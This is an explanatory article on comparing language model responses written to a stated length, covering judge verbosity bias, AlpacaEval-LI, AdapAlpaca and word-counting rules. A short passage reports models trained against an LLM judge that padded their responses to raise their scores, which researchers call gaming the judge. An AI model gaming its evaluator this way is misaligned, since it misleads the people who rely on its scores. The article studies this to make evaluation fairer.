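# Comparing language model responses written to the same requested length

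## Why state a length before comparing responses

In pairwise comparison, two language models answer the same prompt, a judge picks the better response, and each model's score is the share of prompts it wins. Developers use the method for open-ended requests, such as drafting a letter or explaining a law, which have many acceptable responses and no answer key. A well-known weakness is that both human and automatic judges tend to favour longer responses, so a model can win more often by writing more. One remedy is to state a length in the prompt and compare quality only between responses that kept to it.

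### Pairwise comparison and the win rate

AlpacaEval, a widely used benchmark, is a typical case. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, describe a fixed set of 805 instructions that stand in for what people ask a chatbot. For each instruction one fixed model (GPT-4 Turbo, in their version) supplies the reference response. The tested model writes its own response to the same instruction, and a judge compares the two. Over N prompts the win rate is

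$$W = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i$$

where s_i is 1 if the tested model's response wins on prompt i, ½ if the judge declares a tie, and 0 if it loses. A model with 400 wins, 25 ties and 380 losses on the 805 instructions would score 51.2 percent. (AlpacaEval's judge returns a probability that the tested response is better, and s_i is then that probability.) A model that competes against its own responses scores 50, and swapping the two models turns W into 100 − W. The number is always relative to the reference: 60 percent against a weak reference and 60 percent against a strong one are different achievements.

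Most benchmarks of this kind now use an LLM judge, a language model instructed to say which of two responses is better, because human judges are slow and expensive. The prompt may force a choice or allow a tie. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) also describes a four-option version that separates "both good" from "both bad". LLM judges agree with people fairly well. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 of them on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions with expert verdicts. Excluding pairs that the experts had called a tie, the judges picked the experts' choice 79 to 85 percent of the time. Some of that agreement is due to chance, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was between 0.38 and 0.51.

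### How much length moves the win rate

Verbosity bias is a judge's tendency to prefer the longer response more than its content merits. Preferring the longer response isn't always bias, because it often does contain more of what the user wanted.

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) measured how much length instructions alone can change a win rate. GPT-4 answered the AlpacaEval instructions five times, each time with a different word range to stay within. GPT-4 then judged each set against the responses it had written to the same instructions without a length requirement. The November 2023 preview version of GPT-4 was therefore the test model, reference and judge.

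| Requested length (words) | Mean length (words) | Win rate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (the reference responses) | 364 | 50.0 |
| 0–200 | 146 | 20.7 |
| 200–400 | 355 | 47.3 |
| 400–600 | 541 | 62.6 |
| 600–800 | 708 | 71.2 |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 67.0 |

With the same model and the same knowledge, the win rate ranges over 50 points depending on length. At 355 words, close to its default length, the model roughly breaks even with itself, as it should. The longest responses did not win most often. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to very long responses becoming less consistent, which is plausible, though they did not test it separately. These results come from a three-year-old model judging its own writing, and there is no reason to expect a current judge to show the same curve or peak at the same length.

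Verbosity bias does not account for the whole 50-point range. GPT-4 wrote more content when it had more room, and its longest set of responses used almost three times as many distinct words as its shortest. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues pasted GPT-4's default response three times in a row, which added length but no information, and the result lost to the single copy more often than it won. They conclude that length affects results mainly through how much information a response contains. Their data fit this conclusion but don't show how much of the extra information deserved the extra wins.

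Isolating length bias requires changing a response's length without changing its merit. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, built 50 pairs in which one response is a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long and with no new facts. A fair judge should call a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the longer response minus the share on which it picks the shorter. Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o was about neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly towards the shorter response at −0.12, though a margin of six pairs is weak evidence. Soumik also cut 25 complete responses to about 40 percent of their length. All five judges chose the complete version at least 88 percent of the time, which suggests that they can recognise real completeness, even though three of them also reward padding.

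Norman and colleagues tested the same five judges, along with sixteen others released up to March 2026, and found almost no effect of length. On MT-Bench, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict stayed below 0.011 for every judge. For Llama 3.3-70B, the judge most affected by length in Soumik's test, it was 0.001. I don't think these results contradict Soumik's.

The MT-Bench pairs are ordinary responses by different models, and the longer one is sometimes better and sometimes worse, so a judge's preference for padding can average out. Soumik's pairs were built to expose that preference. Norman and colleagues warn that their figure comes from one judging prompt and one way of measuring, and they do not claim that the bias is gone. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that a given judge has the bias or lacks it.

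### What goes wrong when length counts

A leaderboard that rewards length misleads people who use it to choose models. Dubois and colleagues asked several models to be either as concise or as detailed as possible, then scored them with AlpacaEval. The November 2023 GPT-4 scored 22.9 percent when asked to be concise and 64.3 percent when asked to be detailed. Claude 2.1 rose from 15.7 to 24.4 percent when asked to be detailed, overtaking the June 2023 GPT-4, which scored 15.8 percent with no such instruction. When Dubois and colleagues adjusted the scores for length, proprietary models, which often wrote less, climbed the leaderboard, and open models trained on human feedback fell the most. We would expect this pattern if developers had been exploiting length, knowingly or not.

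Training makes the problem worse, because a model learns to produce whatever the judge rewards. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write step-by-step instructions, using an LLM judge that looked for critical failures as a source of reward. When the models were also rewarded for staying near the length of a reference procedure, they did so. Without that additional reward, their responses grew to as much as 1.34 to 1.53 times the reference length, and their scores rose, which the researchers attribute to gaming the judge.

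The bias can also enter earlier, through the preference data. In 14 public datasets of human and machine preferences, Hu and colleagues found that the chosen responses were generally longer than the rejected ones. They then tested ten reward models, which learn from such data to score responses during training. On average, these models scored GPT-4's detailed responses highest, its default ones next, and its concise ones lowest. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes this as a shortcut in which the reward model learns to give longer responses higher scores even where the extra text does not help.

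Some of the growth in length is useful. Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, trained two models on open-ended tasks, first for quality alone and then with a bonus for the shorter among the good responses. The bonus cut output, including the models' reasoning, by about a third and kept 98 to 102 percent of the gain in quality. Two other ways of discouraging length cut about as much but kept only 68 to 76 percent of the gain. About a third of the text was dispensable, but quality apparently depended on which third was cut.

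### The right length is often undefined

Yuan, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, trace the problem to the prompt rather than the judge. Their example is "Give me information about Coco Gauff". A few sentences or several pages about the tennis player would both be reasonable responses. A judge who sees one of each has to guess which the user wanted. Because that guess affects the verdict, two careful people could agree on every fact about both responses and still pick different winners.

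On this view, improving the judge cannot fix the comparison, because the prompt lacks the information needed to decide which response is better. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose stating a length in the prompt, and they rebuilt AlpacaEval this way as AlpacaEval-LI. A response padded beyond the limit then violates an instruction, so the padding no longer helps it win.

Stating a length adds little when the task more or less fixes it, as in a request to translate a sentence. But ordinary prompts rarely state a length. Yuan and colleagues found explicit lengths in only three of AlpacaEval's 805 instructions.

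### Longer responses may really be better

One objection is that users may want the longer response, in which case a judge is right to prefer it. Hu and colleagues found support for this when they asked 25 people who work in the technology industry to compare GPT-4's concise and detailed responses with its default ones. The concise responses had a win rate of 16.0 percent with GPT-4 as judge and 10.8 percent with the people, while the detailed responses had win rates of 65.8 and 61.6 percent. The people therefore liked detailed responses nearly as much as GPT-4 did, and liked concise ones less. Yuan and colleagues also concede that the bias may reflect a natural human preference for longer, more detailed responses.

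Extra length may make a response better, and people may also share the judge's preference for length. These verdicts cannot separate the two effects. Stating a length lets an evaluator compare responses without first settling whether longer is better. If both models are limited to 200 words, nobody has to decide how much credit a 700-word response deserves for its extra 500 words. The question remains only when compliant responses differ in length, such as one of 120 words and one of 195 under a 200-word cap.

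A drawback of stating a length is that the win rate then measures how well a model writes at that length, but not how well it chooses a length itself. That skill matters when a user asks about Coco Gauff, for example, without naming a length. An evaluator who wants to know how a model behaves by default can't learn that from prompts that state a length.

### Three remedies

Instead of stating a length in the prompt, researchers can control for length after the responses are written. One way is to adjust the scores. The length-controlled win rate of Dubois and colleagues uses regression to estimate the result had both responses been equally long. Arena, which ranks models by the votes of people who compare their responses, also includes response length in its regression. Another way is to compare only responses of similar length. Hu and colleagues keep reference responses in five length bands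 and compare each tested response with the reference from its band. *SERL* (2025), a training method, counts only comparisons between responses of sufficiently similar length.

The third remedy is to state the length before the models respond. It is the only one that gives them a target length while they write. Both models can then select what to include for the same amount of space, and correcting a finished response cannot reproduce that selection.

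## Setting the length and preparing the reference responses

An evaluator who puts a length in the prompt must decide how to phrase it, how to choose the number, and who writes the reference response. These choices determine how much two compliant responses can differ in length and which is likely to be longer.

### Cap, target or range

Most evaluators count words. *Separating Constraint Compliance from Semantic Accuracy* (2025), a benchmark in which models explain scientific concepts under a strict word count, gives good reasons to do so: a word count is unambiguous, a program can check it, and real users often have word limits.

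A requested length can be a cap ("80 words or less"), a target with a tolerance, or a range. Yuan and colleagues trained a small Llama 3 model to follow length instructions and gave it a prompt from a user who wanted help learning nicer handwriting. The model wrote 12, 31 and 70 words under caps of 20, 40 and 80 words, and 456 words with no cap. The table shows whether these four responses, and two invented ones of 77 and 86 words, meet each of three requests for about 80 words.

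| Response length (words) | Cap: at most 80 | Target: 80 ± 10% (72 to 88) | Range: 50 to 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | Compliant | Too short | Too short |
| 31 | Compliant | Too short | Too short |
| 70 | Compliant | Too short | Compliant |
| 77 (invented) | Compliant | Compliant | Compliant |
| 86 (invented) | Too long | Compliant | Compliant |
| 456 | Too long | Too long | Too long |

The 12-word response reads "Yes, I'd be happy to help you improve your handwriting skills!" It contains no advice but still satisfies the 80-word cap. A judge could therefore have to compare two compliant responses, one of 12 words and the other of 77.

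A target keeps the two responses much closer. With tolerance t, the longest compliant response can exceed the shortest by a factor of at most

$$\frac{L_{\max}}{L_{\min}} = \frac{1+t}{1-t}$$

which is 1.22 for a tolerance of 10 percent and 1.5 for 20 percent. For the range in the table the factor is 2.

The drawback of a target is that it rejects more responses, including decent ones. The 70-word response gives the user three usable tips but misses the tolerance by two words. *LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured how much harder it is to meet an exact length. It gave 26 models 360 tasks at ten lengths between 16 and 8,192 words, phrased as "equal to", "at most" or "at least", and scored compliance from 0 to 100. With "at most", 19 models scored above 90. With "equal to", 23 scored below 60, and the best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 75.4. It missed the requested length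 by 13 percent on average, which is outside a 10 percent tolerance, although the very long requests, which most models handled badly, probably inflate that figure. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so an evaluator should test a tolerance on a few current models before adopting it.

A tighter tolerance makes the result depend more on a model's ability to count. *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025) uses the strictest measure, the share of outputs that match the target length exactly. *LARFT* (2026) allows some deviation from the target. Strictness makes sense in both papers because they study length following itself. In a quality comparison, the length only has to be close enough to the target that it no longer influences the judge.

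Some scoring rules from that literature are also too lenient on long responses for this purpose. Zhang and colleagues penalise a shortfall more than an excess, because a user can delete surplus text. Under their formula for exact lengths, a response that is 10 percent too short loses 39 points and one that is 10 percent too long loses 18. That is reasonable for someone who needs a long document, but it doesn't suit a comparison meant to stop models from winning by writing more.

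A target with a tolerance and a range can accept the same responses, but they give the model different information. If the prompt asks for 80 words and the evaluator privately accepts 72 to 88, the model has to guess how much precision matters. It would know if the prompt asked for "between 72 and 88 words". Stating the tolerance seems fairer, but evaluators have less experience with ranges. Yuan and colleagues, for example, say they did not address instructions such as "write 100-300 words".

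A lower limit alone does not help against verbosity bias, because a model can still pad its response without penalty. Yuan and colleagues tried an "at least" version of their benchmark, and Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, built one version with "or less" and another with "or more". A lower limit is useful for testing whether a model can write at length when asked.

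For most open-ended prompts, a maximum length is a sensible first choice because people phrase requests that way and models follow it most easily. If the lengths of trial responses vary widely and often fall far below the maximum, the simplest fix is to add a minimum.

### One length for all prompts or one for each

Using a single length for the whole prompt set makes the result easy to describe, for example as how well the models write in 200 words. This works when every prompt can be answered well at that length. Zhang and colleagues could apply the same ten lengths to all their tasks because they chose tasks that allow both brief and detailed responses. In a mixed set such as AlpacaEval, 200 words would be more than a definition needs and barely enough for a week's travel plan.

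The alternative is to choose a length for each prompt. The best basis for that choice is the intended use, when the evaluator knows it. Yuan and colleagues point out that the expected length is often clear from the setting, such as whether the user listens to the response or reads it on a phone or laptop. For a general benchmark the setting is unknown, so researchers have taken the length from existing answers.

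*L-Eval* (An, Gong and colleagues, 2023) did this early on, for a slightly different reason. It is a benchmark of questions about long documents, with reference answers that people wrote or checked. Metrics such as ROUGE-L and F-1 score a response by the words and phrases it shares with the reference answer, and the scores fall sharply when the response is much longer than the reference. On a set of questions from Google searches, Anthropic's Claude-100k wrote an average of 135 more words than the reference answers and got an F-1 score of only 9.84 out of 100.

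An and colleagues fixed this by putting the reference answer's word count into the prompt. For example, they added "We need a 50-word summary" to "Please summarize the opinions of the professor". On the search questions, Claude-100k's answers were then only one word too long on average, and its F-1 score rose to 57.76. The answers themselves probably did not improve nearly that much. With GPT-4 as judge, Claude-100k's win rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo on the same questions fell from 56.2 to 51.0 percent. The requested length may also have hinted at the answer, since a request for two words suggests a name or a date.

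The human comparison is better evidence that stating a length helps. Three doctoral students rated seven models' responses to 85 questions on a scale from 1 to 5, with and without the length instruction. Every model's average rating was higher with the instruction, and Claude-100k's rose from 3.08 to 4.04. An and colleagues also compared the human ranking of the models with the automatic rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of models and −1 when they disagree on every pair. With the length instruction, tau rose from 0.5 to 0.8 for ROUGE-L, and to 1 for GPT-4 as judge.

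GPT-4 ranked the models almost as people did even without the length instruction, so the instruction could improve its ranking only slightly. Without stated lengths, GPT-3.5 as judge preferred Llama 2 13B to GPT-3.5 Turbo 55.8 percent of the time, though people rated the Llama model clearly lower, at 2.31 against 3.00. With stated lengths, it preferred the Llama model 48.1 percent of the time, which put the two models in the same order as the human ratings. Seven models make only 21 pairs, so reversing one pair changes Kendall's tau by almost 0.1. The study is small, but it suggests that stating a length can help both a weak judge and a word-matching metric.

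### The construction of AlpacaEval-LI and MT-Bench-LI

Most open-ended prompts have no reference answer whose length an evaluator could borrow. Yuan and colleagues used the responses of other models instead. They built AlpacaEval-LI as follows:

1. They took AlpacaEval's 805 instructions and dropped the three that already state a length, which left 802.
2. For each instruction they collected the responses of three strong models of the time, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large. None of the three had any length instruction.
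3. They counted the words and made the shortest response's length the cap for that prompt.
4. They placed the cap in front of the original instruction with a fixed template: "Answer the following instruction using MAX_LEN words or less."
5. They kept the shortest response itself as the reference response.

Suppose the three models respond to a request for a recipe with 310, 240 and 190 words. The tested model then gets the same request with a limit of 190 words, and an LLM judge compares its response with the 190-word one. If the tested model exceeds the limit, even by one word, it automatically loses the comparison.

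This rule ensures that at least one capable model has already answered each prompt at the required length, and that the reference response always complies. Meeting the cap also takes some effort, because most models would exceed it by default. Most of the caps fall between 50 and 300 words.

MT-Bench-LI follows the same steps with the 80 questions of MT-Bench, which cover eight categories from writing to coding. Yuan and colleagues left out the follow-up turn of each question for simplicity and sampled three caps per question, which gave 240 prompts. A model that knows nothing about a question will probably do badly under all three caps, so an evaluator who calculates a margin of error should group the three versions of each question together. Otherwise, the result will look more certain than it is.

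Taking the shortest response has a less obvious effect on who writes the references. Yuan and colleagues argue that the references are of high quality because the three models score well on AlpacaEval, with length-controlled win rates of 50, 40.5 and 32.7 percent for GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large. But the three did not contribute equally. Without a length instruction, GPT-4 Turbo's responses exceed the caps on 91.1 percent of the prompts, Claude 3 Opus's on 57.8 percent and Mistral Large's on 49.7 percent. A response by one of these models stays within the cap only if it was the shortest of the three. It follows that Mistral Large, the weakest of them, wrote about half of the references, Claude 3 Opus about 42 percent and GPT-4 Turbo only about 9 percent. (The shares add up to slightly more than 100, presumably because of ties.)

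The rule can also pick a response that is short for a bad reason. If one of the three models declines a harmless request in 15 words, the cap becomes 15 words and the refusal becomes the reference. Adding a fourth model can lower the caps but never raise them. Anyone who reuses the rule should read the shortest references before running the benchmark.

### The reference had an easier task

In AlpacaEval-LI, the tested model has to follow a length instruction, but the model that wrote the reference response had none. Yuan and colleagues set the limit to the length of that reference response. The tested model therefore has to fit its material within the limit while keeping track of its word count. GPT-4 Turbo, which averages 324 words on AlpacaEval without a limit, usually has to leave out a good deal.

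The lengths are also unequal, because the reference is exactly at the cap and a compliant response can only match its length or be shorter. In the recipe example, a model that leaves a safety margin writes 165 words, 25 fewer than the reference. If the judge has a verbosity bias, it now works against compliant responses, so the design has reversed the bias instead of removing it, and a model does best by writing right up to the limit.

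Both effects lower the win rate, so 50 percent on AlpacaEval-LI is harder to reach than it sounds. They affect comparisons between two tested models less, because both models receive the same prompts and are judged against the same references. The handicap is therefore roughly the same for each, apart from any difference in how close to the cap they write. Mistral Large is a special case because the reference is its own unconstrained response on about half of the prompts.

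### AdapAlpaca fits the reference to the response

AdapAlpaca, the benchmark of Hu and colleagues, reverses this arrangement by giving the length instruction to the writer of the reference response instead of the tested model.

The references are the five sets of GPT-4 responses from the previous section, one for each 200-word range up to 1,000 words. Most AlpacaEval responses fall within these ranges. The tested model receives the instruction with no length requirement, and its response is compared with the reference for the matching range. For example, a 270-word response is compared with the reference that GPT-4 wrote for 200 to 400 words.

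Because the tested model is not given a length, it cannot violate one, and the evaluator sees how it writes by default. But the prompt stays as ambiguous as before, and a response that rambles to 900 words is just compared with a reference of about the same length.

The matching is also rather coarse. The references average 146 words in the lowest range and 355 in the next, so a 195-word response is likely to be longer than its reference, while a 205-word response is likely to be much shorter. Ten extra words can therefore mean being compared with a considerably stronger reference. A 200-word range also allows larger relative differences between short responses than between long ones. In the top range, from 800 to 1,000 words, one response can be at most a quarter longer than another, but the lowest range has no such limit.

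This matters for Hu and colleagues' main use of AdapAlpaca, which is to find out how much of the benefit of direct preference optimisation (DPO) is due to longer output. DPO trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Hu and colleagues compared three sizes of an open model, Tülu 2, before and after DPO.

| Tülu 2 size (parameters) | Mean length before and after DPO (words) | Gain on AlpacaEval (points) | Gain on AdapAlpaca (points) |
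| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 billion | 204 → 283 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| 13 billion | 193 → 277 | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| 70 billion | 184 → 267 | 8.3 | 7.0 |

Between a sixth and a third of the gain disappears when the reference matches the response in length. Hu and colleagues conclude that DPO does improve the models and that length exaggerates the improvement. That is probably right, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The mean response lengths are close to the 200-word boundary before DPO and well above it afterwards. Many responses must have moved into the next range, where the references are more than twice as long on average. Part of the lost gain may come from comparing responses with these stronger references.

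### Giving both writers the same instruction

Neither design compares two responses written to the same requested length.

| | AlpacaEval-LI and MT-Bench-LI | AdapAlpaca |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the tested model receive a length? | Yes, a cap | No |
| Did the reference's writer receive a length? | No | Yes, a 200-word range |
| Can a judged response be longer than the reference? | No | Yes, within the range |
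| Can it be much shorter than the reference? | Yes | Only within the range |
| Do all tested models face the same reference? | Yes | Only if their responses fall in the same range |

An evaluator can get reference responses written to the requested length with little extra work. After setting the length for each prompt, by whatever method, the evaluator sends the complete prompt, including the length instruction, to the model that will supply the references. If a response misses the requested length, the evaluator requests another, and uses the first compliant response as the reference, because picking the best of several would give the reference another advantage. If the model still fails after, say, ten attempts, the requested length is probably unsuitable for that prompt.

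When the requested length is a maximum, a reference written this way will usually stop somewhat short of it, as the tested responses do. Some difference in length remains, but either response can be the longer one, so the design no longer determines in advance which one the difference favours.

The evaluator can check the result by running the reference model again as though it were a tested model. Its compliant-only win rate should be near 50 percent, since it is competing with itself under the same instruction. There is no reason to expect this in AlpacaEval-LI, because its references come from three different sources and were written without a length limit.

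The choice of reference model depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. Cai and colleagues were testing a training method, so they compared each trained model with the model it was trained from. This shows directly whether the training helped, but scores are not comparable between models with different starting points. A leaderboard therefore needs one fixed reference for all models. Ideally, the reference model is not also the judge, since a judge may favour its own style. Hu and colleagues used GPT-4 in both roles and name this as a limitation.

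AlpacaEval-LI's approach is cheaper because its references already existed and only their lengths had to be counted. The symmetrical design requires new references for every new length. For 802 prompts this is a small expense today, and the extra fairness seems worth it whenever the win rate itself matters, not just the ranking.

### Prompts that should carry no stated length

Some prompts should not specify a length. Zhang and colleagues sort tasks by how much freedom they leave over the length of the response. For some tasks, such as labelling the parts of speech in a sentence, length is irrelevant to the goal. Others, such as deciding whether an email is spam, have a more or less constant output. In translation, the length depends on the input. Only open-ended questions, summaries, stories and similar tasks can sensibly have either short or long responses, and Zhang and colleagues restricted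 their benchmark to these. They removed questions whose answer is a single fact, a yes or no, or a choice among options. Their example is a question asking for the sum of 3 and 5, where a 2,000-word explanation would not be useful.

A tight cap can also penalize correct answers. If the cap is the length of the shortest of three responses to a factual question, and that response has six words, a model that answers correctly in a seven-word sentence loses.

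Researchers disagree on whether to use mathematics problems. Zhang and colleagues rejected GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, because its notation and equations make it difficult to control length meaningfully. They wrote new reasoning problems that allow either a brief conclusion or a detailed justification. Yuan and colleagues did use GSM8K, with caps between 10 and 90 percent of the length of the official solution. Their trained model never exceeded a cap, but they report only violation rates for this test, and a model can meet any cap by leaving out the solution. Zhang and colleagues' choice is better for comparing quality.

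The same reasoning applies to proofs and code. The statement to be proved largely determines how long a complete proof must be, and a cap below that length forces the model to skip steps. A judge would then have to weigh a gap in the argument against a violated instruction. In code, a word limit rewards dense expressions and missing error handling, and words are a poor unit for measuring a program's length. MT-Bench has ten questions in each of its eight categories, so 60 of MT-Bench-LI's 240 prompts put a word cap on mathematics or coding. When users care about length in such tasks, they mostly care about the explanation around the code. An evaluator can limit only the explanation ("explain the function in at most 50 words") and let the program be any length.

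Yuan and colleagues dropped prompts that already contain a length because a second limit might contradict the first. An evaluator could instead keep these prompts and use the length the user asked for. Prompts that cannot take a length are best kept in a separate group, scored with tests or an answer key where possible, and reported separately from the length-instructed win rate.

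## Checking which responses met the requested length

A program that checks whether responses met the requested length may count words differently than people do. The 12-word handwriting response in the previous section has only 11 words by an ordinary count. Yuan and colleagues got 12 because their program splits "I'd" in two. Under a cap of 11 words, their program would have rejected a response that most people would accept.

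### Words, characters and tokens

Length can also be measured in characters, which are less ambiguous to count than words. Character counts suit headlines, form fields and languages such as Chinese, which puts no spaces between words. LIFEBench, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, measures its Chinese responses in characters for this reason. For ordinary English prompts, the drawback is that few people can picture how long 1,200 characters is.

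Tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write, are a poor unit for setting a length limit in the prompt, even though model providers already report them. Each developer splits text differently, so a limit of 300 tokens allows one model more words than another.

Models also follow token limits badly. In *Length Value Model*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models LIFEBench's tasks with targets of 32 to 1,024 tokens. When the prompt asked for an exact number, GPT-5.4 missed it by 135 percent on average, Gemini 3.1 Pro by 91 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 by 66 percent. The models mostly wrote too much. On a compliance scale from 0 to 100, these three scored at least 98.9 when the target was a minimum, but only 51.5 to 70.7 when it was a maximum.

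### Why two counters disagree

Yuan and colleagues' counter uses NLTK, a Python library for processing text, to split the response into words and punctuation marks. It then discards the punctuation marks and counts what is left. NLTK splits contractions, so "don't" becomes "do" and "n't". *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead splits the response at every space or line break and counts the pieces, whatever they contain.

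Suppose a prompt asks for advice on cooking mushrooms in 20 words or less, and a model writes this (invented) response:

```
- Don't wash the mushrooms; they'll go soggy.
- Wipe them with a damp cloth.
- Cook in a well-heated pan.
```

| Part of the response | Split at spaces | NLTK-based counter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three bullet marks | 3 | 0 |
| "Don't" and "they'll" | 2 | 4 |
| "well-heated" | 1 | 1 |
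| The other 15 words | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 21 | 20 |
| Verdict under a 20-word cap | Too long | Compliant |

A person would count 18 words. LIFEBench's counter gives 19 because it counts each unbroken run of letters, digits and apostrophes as a word. It therefore ignores the bullets and keeps contractions whole, but splits "well-heated" in two.

These differences don't matter for a response far from the limit. But a model writing to fill the allowed length will often stop close to the limit, and then the style of its response can determine whether it passes. The NLTK-based counter adds an extra word for every contraction in a chatty response, and splitting at spaces adds one for every bullet in a list. The NLTK-based counter also counts each straight double quotation mark as a word, because NLTK replaces the mark with a two-character symbol that the punctuation filter misses.

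A comparison should use the same counter throughout, including for the reference responses if their lengths set the caps, and publish it with the results, though none of these counters is the correct one. A model's own count can't replace the counter, because models were often wrong when Zhang and colleagues asked them to report the length of what they had just written. GLM-4-9B-Chat reported the number in the instruction even when its response had a different length.

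### How a tolerance changes the verdict

With a tolerance of 5 percent, a 20-word cap accepts up to 21 words, and the mushroom response passes under all three counters. The tolerance only moves the boundary, so some responses will still pass under one counter and fail under another. With a 200-word cap, the tolerance allows ten extra words, which is enough to cover most differences in how counters treat contractions and bullets. The prompt should still give the limit as 200 words.

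A wider tolerance can greatly increase a model's measured compliance. Zhan and colleagues gave models 100 short factual or explanatory requests, first with an exact length of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, then with a range of 8 to 12 words. For the six models in the main results of both tests, compliance averaged 47 percent with the exact lengths and 89 percent with the range. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 58 to 100 percent, while Claude Haiku 4.5 rose only from 55 to 74 percent. An evaluator should therefore fix the tolerance before seeing any results, and can afterwards recompute the violation rate at tolerances of 0, 5 and 10 percent to show how much it changes.

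### What belongs in the count

A sensible rule is to count the text that the judge reads. This includes headings and openings such as "Here is a short summary", since the user has to read them too. It excludes formatting symbols such as bullets and asterisks, which a program can remove by converting the markdown to plain text before counting.

Splitting code at spaces counts `x=a+b` as one word and `x = a + b` as five, though the two do the same thing. If the prompt limits only the explanation, the word-counting program should skip the code blocks. Comments inside the code then aren't counted, so the evaluator needs to look for unusually long ones.

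A citation such as "(Smith et al., 2024)" has four words, so ten of them take up a fifth of a 200-word response. An evaluator can exempt citations from the word count if the prompt mentions the exemption. The judge should then see the responses with the citations removed, because a model could otherwise put extra material in its source notes.

Hidden reasoning, which some models produce before their final response, should not count toward the response's length because neither the user nor the judge reads it. Token totals from a provider often include it, which is another reason not to use them. Reasoning can still affect whether a response meets the requested length. Zhang and colleagues followed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning on three requested lengths and found that the model drafted a response, counted its words and revised it. This helped somewhat at 16 words but failed at the longer lengths.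 Evaluators should therefore run both models with the reasoning settings they intend to compare, and state those settings in the report.

Very short responses need a separate check. An empty response has zero words and satisfies any cap, so the program has to treat it as a failure. A response may also look very short because of a fault in the evaluator's own software. In the tests by Zhan and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash's saved responses averaged about three words whether the prompt asked for 8, 10 or 12, and none of them complied. The researchers had not kept the raw output, so they could not rule out that their program had saved only part of each response. They left both Gemini models out of their main results. Evaluators can catch such a problem early by keeping the raw output and reading the shortest responses.

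### Measures of compliance

The violation rate is the simplest measure and the one a quality comparison needs most. For N responses with requested lengths $L_i$ and counted lengths $\ell_i$, the violation rate under a cap is

$$V = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\ell_i > L_i]$$

where the bracket equals 1 if the response is too long and 0 otherwise. For a target with tolerance t, the condition in the bracket becomes $|\ell_i - L_i| > tL_i$.

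The violation rate treats a response that is one word too long like one that is twice as long as requested. Researchers who study length following usually want to tell these apart. LIFEBench's Length Deviation is the relative error:

$$LD = \frac{\ell - L}{L}$$

Errors in opposite directions cancel when averaged. An empty response and one of 128 words would together have a mean deviation of zero from a 64-word target. Zhang and colleagues therefore also use a Length Score, which for exact targets is

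$$LS = \begin{cases}100\,e^{5LD} & \text{if } LD < 0\\ 100\,e^{-2LD} & \text{if } LD \ge 0\end{cases}$$

For caps, every response within the limit scores 100 and the second line applies to the rest.

LongBench-Write, a 2024 benchmark for long writing tasks, is more lenient:

$$S_l = \begin{cases}100\,\max\!\left(0,\ 1-\dfrac{\ell/L-1}{3}\right) & \text{if } \ell > L\\[2ex] 100\,\max\!\left(0,\ 1-\dfrac{L/\ell-1}{2}\right) & \text{if } \ell \le L\end{cases}$$

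Its score reaches zero only when a response is four times as long as requested, or a third as long. The table applies all these measures to a request for 200 words.

| Response length (words) | Length Deviation | Cap of 200 | 200 ± 10% | Length Score (exact target) | LongBench-Write score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | −50% | Compliant | Too short | 8.2 | 50.0 |
| 180 | −10% | Compliant | Compliant | 60.7 | 94.4 |
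| 210 | +5% | Too long | Compliant | 90.5 | 98.3 |
| 400 | +100% | Too long | Too long | 13.5 | 66.7 |

An average score cannot replace the violation rate. A model that exceeds every cap by 5 percent and one that obeys nine caps out of ten but ignores the tenth entirely may both have an average Length Score of about 90. If responses over the cap lose automatically, the first model loses every comparison and the second loses a tenth of them this way. The high scores for caps in LIFEBench therefore do not show that violations were rare.

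### Compliance rates past and present

In early tests, models often exceeded the length limits they were given. In 2024, Yuan and colleagues found on AlpacaEval-LI that stating the limit reduced the share of responses over it from 91.1 to 46.1 percent for the November 2023 GPT-4 Turbo. The other models they tested had violation rates from 7.0 percent (Llama 3 8B) to 49.3 percent (the April 2024 GPT-4 Turbo), and the largest models were not the most compliant. Violations became more common with tighter limits, and a Llama 2 70B model with ordinary preference training exceeded almost all of the limits when the researchers cut them to a tenth of their original size. When the same base model was trained on examples with length instructions, its violation rate stayed below 10 percent throughout.

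LIFEBench showed in 2025 that compliance depends on the requested length and the task. With exact targets, o3-mini's Length Score was above 80 for requests of up to 128 words and above 70 for requests of up to 2,048. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 81 at 256 words to 37 at 2,048. No model stayed above 40 at 4,096 words or more. Of the 26 models, 19 scored lowest on summaries of long documents, and a separate test suggests that the long input was partly responsible.

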